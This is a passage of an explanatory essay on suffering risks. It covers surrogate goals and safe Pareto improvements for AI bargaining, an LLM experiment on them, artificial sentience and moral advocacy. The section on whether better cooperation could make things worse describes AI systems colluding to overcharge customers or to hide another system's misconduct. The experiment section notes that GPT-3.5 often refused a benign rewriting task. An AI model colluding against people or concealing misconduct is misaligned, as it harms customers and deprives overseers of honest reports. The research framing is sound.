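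B has a reason to cheat, too. Once A is threatening something harmless, B would like its agent to refuse every time. B could secretly tell the agent to do so, or choose a more stubborn one. If A suspects this, it will ignore the surrogate goal. Oesterheld considers this a real limitation. As a partial solution, he suggests that B use the agent it already uses in disputes where surrogate goals are impossible, so that A can see how the agent normally behaves.

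A possible problem is that the agent, which now wants to prevent platinum spheres, has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect that one, and then another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had independently thought of a similar idea, concluded that it fails because an agent would not keep such a goal after reflecting on it. Baumann thinks developers could solve this by making the agent value its new goals as they are, although he admits that nobody knows exactly how.

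Surrogate goals are harder to use when more than two parties are involved. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, but a threat to make the sphere in her surrogate goal affects only her. An extortionist who wants to pressure the whole family will still threaten her life unless the relatives choose related surrogate goals.

### Improving a game without predicting it

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a term used by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, and may leave some better off, however the original game would have turned out. An ordinary deal lacks this guarantee, and if two players each expect to win, no compromise will look like an improvement to both.

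In Oesterheld's example, two countries each ask a commission of experts whether to send troops into a disputed desert. The countries could agree to each send a person with a flag instead of troops, and tell their commissions to consider two flags in the desert as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, but the worst outcome is now two people with flags.

The latest work adds payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding agreement turns their answers into real actions and payments. The results compare as follows:

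| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The extra value comes from a third move in which one player concedes completely, giving the other 8 and getting nothing. No player would normally make this move, but it produces a larger total than any other outcome, and the payments divide that total between the players. If both players dare, a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve, with a 5 in 12 chance of the crash. The agreement can't rule out the crash, because then both players would be more willing to dare. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players' incentives stay the same. A surrogate goal can remove the real harm entirely because the agent still regards the harmless event as a disaster.

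In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their additions, especially payments, made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. All of this assumes the players can make binding joint agreements.

Filan objected that there may be many safe improvements, each better for a different player, so the players could start arguing again over which to adopt. Oesterheld conceded that in some cases this would make the idea useless. But if war is worse for both sides than giving up the territory, either side can accept the other's favourite proposal and still do better than it would in a war. The idea therefore works best against the most destructive conflicts, which are also the ones Baumann cares about most.

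### From a private idea to experiments

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld thought of surrogate goals in 2016 while working there, and Baumann named and published the idea in 2017. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2020 research agenda included it in a larger programme on how advanced AI systems might come into conflict. Later that year, Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

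Research on this subject has since relied less on imagined future systems. Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, cites the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices suddenly collapsed for no good reason, partly because of how trading algorithms interacted. Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same aims may fail to coordinate, systems with different aims may come into conflict, and systems may collude when people need them to compete or check each other. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, commitment problems and competitive pressures that favour undesirable behaviour.

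In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that David, a restaurant owner, pay for a directory listing. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers tested whether a language model told to care about burnt money would give in to the second threat as often as it normally gave in to the first. They sampled 20 answers to each scenario and tried several methods on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

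Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired behaviour worked much better. So did a three-step method in which a model detected a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

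The researchers also tested whether burnt money had begun to affect the models' choices when nobody was making a threat. Across 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the further training. Neither method noticeably reduced scores on standard tests of ability.

These results suggest that developers can give a language model a surrogate goal without much disruption to its other behaviour. But the models are old, as the researchers did the extra training in April 2024. They also had to adjust the prompts before testing, because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. No second AI system chose what to threaten, so the experiment did not show whether an extortionist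 would believe in the surrogate goal and switch targets. Each threat in the scenarios also had an obvious harmless substitute, which would be harder to find if the threat drew in third parties or the victim could fight back in several ways. The experiment measured only whether models gave in, so it provides no evidence about how likely AI conflict is to cause suffering, let alone suffering on an astronomical scale.

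### Would capable systems learn to cooperate anyway?

People and institutions have had a long time to develop customs that prevent pointless fights, and AI systems might develop their own. An experiment that Oesterheld described on AXRP suggests they might need help. He and his colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network could see how similar its opponent was to itself, which made it possible to cooperate only with similar opponents. The researchers trained each network in turn to get the best result against the other.

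Networks that began with random behaviour learned not to cooperate with each other. Cooperating with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponent already does the same, so neither network gained by doing so first. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to do well against random opponents, later training led to at least partial cooperation.

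The behavior of small networks in a simple game is weak evidence about highly capable systems, which could discuss their options and might understand the problem better than their designers do. But that understanding may come too late, because a system that has irrevocably committed itself to a threat cannot act on what it learns afterwards. This is a reason to study commitments before developers give AI systems the power to make them, even if those systems would eventually negotiate very well.

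### Could better cooperation make things worse?

Hammond et al. include collusion in their list because cooperation between AI systems can harm people. Systems that set prices could cooperate to overcharge customers, and a system that should report another's misconduct could help hide it. Research that makes AI systems better at cooperating in general might therefore increase some risks while reducing others.

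Surrogate goals are more selective, since they need not make threats more profitable or help AI systems work together against people. But they rely on credible commitment, which extortionists also want. In the example above, A's threat was useless until A could prove that it would attack. If researchers find a way for AI systems to prove what their goals are, the method that makes B's surrogate goal believable can also make A's threat believable.

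Baumann recommends adopting surrogate goals before trying tougher defences, such as a commitment never to give in. An extortionist might punish B for making that commitment, but if B's agent already has a surrogate goal, the punishment may be harmless too.

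## What can be done now, and how would anyone know that it helps?

Surrogate goals address only threats. Most of what Baumann recommends is broader: widening the moral circle, improving politics, and preparing later generations to act. The interview transcript does not cover these subjects, but Baumann discussed them in the first conversation, in his own writing, and in a two-part 2021 interview with the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to widen the moral circle.

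### Whom people care about

Baumann told the Sentience Institute that technology matters, but that outcomes ultimately depend on what people want. Beings with no political power rely on the concern of those who have it. His main precedent is factory farming, which medieval technology could not have supported on today's scale. When the technology arrived, few people cared enough about farm animals to stop the practice. Many people's values have arguably improved over the past 200 years, yet far more animals live in factory farms now than then.

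Even a little concern may do a lot of good. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, a 2017 post, points out that basic welfare laws and stunning animals before slaughter prevent much suffering, even though most people care little about farm animals. He suggests that the first increases in concern might achieve the most, because the easiest reforms come first. The concern has to be consistent, however, since people who love dogs but never think about pigs do nothing to help pigs.

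Factory farming also shows the limits of this argument. Cheap reforms leave in place the suffering that is expensive to remove. When suffering keeps prices down, as in most incidental s-risks, people who care only a little may stop acting on their concern once it costs them money. One response is to make it easier to act on that concern. Clearer Thinking's *Ambitious goals for reducing animal suffering (with Jeff Sebo)* (2026) discusses a global ban on industrial animal farming by 2050, and whether a gradual transition based on price, taste and convenience could overcome people's attachment to meat.

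### Could computers suffer?

Artificial sentience is the capacity of a computer system to have experiences such as pain. Baumann thinks it is probably possible in principle, but in his first conversation with the Future of Life Institute he said this does not mean people will create it, just as they could build a metropolis under the sea but may never do so. Animals are the only known example of sentience, and they evolved to feel pain and pleasure because these help them learn. A program that learns to predict the next word has a very different origin, though Baumann said this does not prove that it feels nothing.

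If sentient programs existed, they could be worse off than farm animals. They would be easy to create in large numbers, useful as workers and entirely at the mercy of whoever ran them. People might base their sympathy on irrelevant features, caring about a cute robot but not about an algorithm running on a chip. Even if most people cared, a few sadists could do a great deal of harm.

Baumann thought it "quite unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" that the language models of 2023 were sentient. He thought AI systems probably would not become sentient in the next 20 or 30 years, provided progress was not too rapid. That condition now looks doubtful. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites the "extraordinary pace of AI progress" as a reason to think systems with morally significant mental states might arrive relatively soon.

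Mogensen also describes possible minds that a simple division into sentient and non-sentient would miss. An AI system might have conscious experiences that never feel good or bad, or pursue goals in sophisticated ways without being conscious. Neither system could suffer in the ordinary sense, so proving that a machine is conscious would not be enough to establish an s-risk.

Many philosophers once confidently denied that animals were sentient, and philosophers today might make the same mistake about machines. People might also attribute feelings to a program that has none, especially if companies design chatbots to seem conscious because artificial friends and romantic partners sell well. Docker worried that this would waste resources. Baumann was more concerned that repeated false alarms could lead AI researchers to ridicule the whole question and then ignore a system that really was suffering.

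He recommended taking precautions while stressing the uncertainty. These aims can conflict because some precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of being sentient, a cautious policy protects all ten, and on average nine of them will not have needed it. People are less likely to feel misled if they were told the 10% figure at the start.

### Can anyone change values for good?

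Baumann calls attempts to spread beneficial values *moral advocacy*. One objection is that values may return to an equilibrium because every campaign provokes its opponents. He gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation whose notorious anti-gay protests may have created more gay-rights activists. Baumann replied in 2017 that compassionate ideas are less likely to provoke people, and that no movement opposed concern for animals. He also cited democracy and feminism as large changes in values that advocates helped bring about.

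The claim about opposition has not held up well. Italy banned meat grown from cells in 2023 and Florida did so in 2024, both partly to defend traditional farming. By 2021, Baumann himself had warned that the animal movement could become toxic and cause a permanent backlash, particularly if it tied itself to other contentious causes. In Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research* (2021), he argued that making eventual success more likely matters more than achieving it a few years sooner.

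Perhaps technology changes values and advocates merely get the credit. Slavery may have ended because of the abolitionists, or because industrialization made it less useful. Baumann thinks technology and values influence each other, since concern for animals speeds up the development of alternatives to meat.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2013 that advocacy is often zero-sum. If every group promotes its own values, their efforts cancel out, and they would all do better to spend the time on something else. Baumann answered that values are rarely exact opposites, and that good arguments help everyone reflect. This answer works well for moral circle expansion, since hardly anyone wants animals to suffer for its own sake. It is weaker for suffering-focused ethics, because people who hope for an enormous, happy civilization lose something if others come to believe that creating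 happy lives is not a priority.

Baumann also argued that advocacy can matter even if values later revert. People persuaded today might help decide how to design AI systems or govern space in the coming decades. That is enough only if some of the important decisions come while they are still around to make them.

### Better politics

Since nobody knows which problems will matter most, Baumann (2020) suggests aiming for a society that works well in 2100. He is especially concerned about political polarization. When opposing camps hate each other, conflicts are more likely to escalate and people are less willing to listen to moral arguments from the other side. He told the Sentience Institute that reducing polarization might therefore do more to prevent s-risks than improving how institutions make decisions.

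According to Rozas, Baumann's book suggests gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, which might make conflict and instability less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering also favours more proportional representation, experiments with citizens' assemblies, and formal ways to consider the interests of future generations and nonhuman beings.

Baumann and Althaus have proposed keeping malevolent people out of power by testing candidates for traits such as psychopathy. An ordinary questionnaire would not work, because a presidential candidate asked whether they have ever killed an animal would know to say no. The test would have to be impossible to cheat, and Baumann said in 2021 that no such test really existed. Voters and politicians would also have to accept it.

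Even less exotic political reforms are hard. Britain has debated voting reform for centuries but still elects its House of Commons by first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Parties that benefit from the existing rules have little reason to change them. Experts also disagree about which voting system is best, and political systems are so complex that a reform may have effects nobody expected.

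Baumann notes a more basic difficulty in a footnote, which is that a government that works well by its citizens' standards may still do badly by the standards of someone who cares about all sentient beings. If voters are indifferent to animals or digital minds, a more competent government might exploit them more efficiently. The value of better politics therefore depends partly on which beings the moral circle includes. He concludes that reform should be a top priority only if people can find proposals that are both achievable and reliably beneficial.

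The Center for Reducing Suffering values institutional reforms because they often outlast the people who introduce them. It also recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy expires unless legislators renew it. The trade-off is that making bad policies easy for later governments to drop also makes good ones easy to drop.

### Predicting effects over centuries

In the first conversation, Baumann said that the distant future is hard to influence because people cannot foresee what will happen and later decision-makers can undo what was done before. If a reform had a 10% chance of being reversed in each decade, it would have a 35% chance of surviving for a century, but only about a 0.5% chance of surviving for 500 years.

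The calculation changes if a *lock-in* occurs, an event that fixes the course of history from then on. A permanent world dictatorship or the arrival of very powerful AI could be such an event. If lock-in comes after 100 years, the reform has a 35% chance of still being in force, and if it is, it might last indefinitely. Baumann told the Sentience Institute that a strong case for longtermism usually needs such an assumption. He considered lock-in plausible but uncertain, and described himself as about 80% convinced of longtermism.

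Even a lasting effect might be harmful. Baumann sees some truth in the view that the distant effects of any action are as likely to be bad as good, and so cancel out, but he thinks this cannot be true of everything. He said the Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law had good reasons to expect their ideas to help, and were right. He said much the same of early animal advocates.

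When the stakes are very large, a small advantage over chance would be enough to justify acting. If an action has a 51% chance of preventing a certain amount of suffering and a 49% chance of causing the same amount, it prevents 2% of that amount on average. But telling a 51% success rate from a coin toss would take the results of roughly 10,000 similar actions. For effects a thousand years away, nobody will see one result in time to learn from it, so people have to rely on arguments.

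The Enlightenment is also a biased sample, because people remember the reformers whose ideas won and turned out well. Docker asked what someone in the 13th century might have done to prevent future suffering, and suggested that premature certainty could have caused great harm. A medieval Christian who reasoned about astronomical stakes might have prioritized saving souls from eternal torment above all else, and supported the persecution of heretics. Baumann observed that Jesus's contemporaries could not have known which preacher would change the world, and that it is hard to divide credit between a founder and later followers.

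Jamie Harris, who interviewed Baumann for the Sentience Institute, had tried to examine the historical record more systematically through case studies of turning points such as the French Revolution. In these cases, some well-placed political leaders had substantial influence, but much depended on chance and on forces that were hard to control. Baumann's examples show that foresight can work, but not how often, and they cover only a few centuries, a much shorter period than the one he hopes to influence.

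Docker suggested working on immediate problems, where people can learn from their mistakes. Baumann replied that campaigners for an animal welfare law will find out whether it passes, but not whether it reduces suffering in the long run. He added that short-term work has uncertain effects too, since most sentient beings are wild animals and nobody knows much about how to help them. But campaigners can learn which messages cause a backlash. Since Baumann regards backlash as a major danger, that feedback is more relevant than his reply implied.

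### Leaving it to better-informed people

Baumann's main answer to this uncertainty is capacity building, which means gathering knowledge, people and resources so that others can act better later. In 2021 he told the Sentience Institute that the community of people working on s-risks should be stable, open-minded and willing to change course, and that "wisdom building" was just as important as recruitment. He does not want the community to grow as fast as possible.

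Two projects then under way at the Center show what he had in mind. Winston Oswald-Drummond was studying why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations. If other civilizations are likely to colonize space anyway, humanity would prevent less suffering by staying at home. Another researcher was asking when a global dictatorship would lead to an s-risk rather than being terrible in other ways.

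Money can also be part of this capacity. At a 5% annual return after inflation, a donation invested for 50 years would grow about elevenfold. Baumann was sympathetic to this approach because he thought s-risks were still relatively far off. But if the decisive events come within ten years, the investment will have grown by at most about 63%, and the donor may have missed the best time to spend it.

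With capacity building, people today don't need to know which policy will be best in 500 years. But it works only if their successors share their goals, know more than they do and recognize when to act. Someone living ten years before a lock-in would have much less to predict than someone living a century before it, so leaving the decision to later people could improve it. If the time to act never comes, or nobody recognizes it, each generation could keep preparing the next without reducing any suffering.

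Baumann acknowledged part of this problem. In the 2023 Sentientism podcast *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he said that such abstract work "might feel a bit unsatisfactory" and warned against people merely discussing things on the internet. In 2021, he had admitted that an uncharitable critic could call much of the existing research "armchair speculation" and said the field needed more evidence.

Baumann's co-founder, Vinding, explores a different response in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. He proposes relating to suffering as a morally virtuous person would, which excludes indifference and passivity as well as cruelty. People can follow this advice without forecasting the distant future, but it gives them less help in choosing between, say, animal advocacy and AI research.

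### Doing harm by trying to help

Docker pointed out in the first conversation that research meant to protect sentient AI could make it easier to build. Baumann agreed, and said people should avoid such research at least until there has been enough moral progress to ensure that artificial minds would be treated well. This advice is hard to reconcile with taking precautions, because researchers need to understand what produces suffering to tell which systems suffer, and that knowledge could also help someone create it.

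Baumann was more enthusiastic about strategic questions, such as when to start advocating for artificial minds and what to call them. Even the word "artificial" might make them seem alien. An early declaration of their rights or welfare could set a precedent before many companies have a financial reason to oppose it, but a clumsy campaign could put people off. He therefore preferred to approach academics and existing animal advocates first, rather than the general public.

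Publishing research can also help malicious people. Baumann compared this risk to that of pandemic research, where discussing vaccines is fairly safe but publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus is not. He was not very worried about general discussion of threats, since anyone can get the idea from a James Bond film.

Moral circle expansion could backfire, because extortionists could exploit people's wider compassion. Rozas considers such scenarios much less plausible than those in which a wider moral circle does great good, but they could still matter more in expected value if they involved enough suffering. Baumann told the Sentience Institute that he took the danger very seriously, but that giving up on moral circle expansion would be going too far.

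Baumann thought the largest risk was that s-risks would become part of the culture war. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) therefore leaves out proposals likely to cause great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether, and looks for common ground with people who hold other values. This makes a backlash less likely, but it also leads Baumann towards causes that already have many supporters, such as better government. The argument that s-risk work is unusually valuable because so few people do it applies less to these causes.
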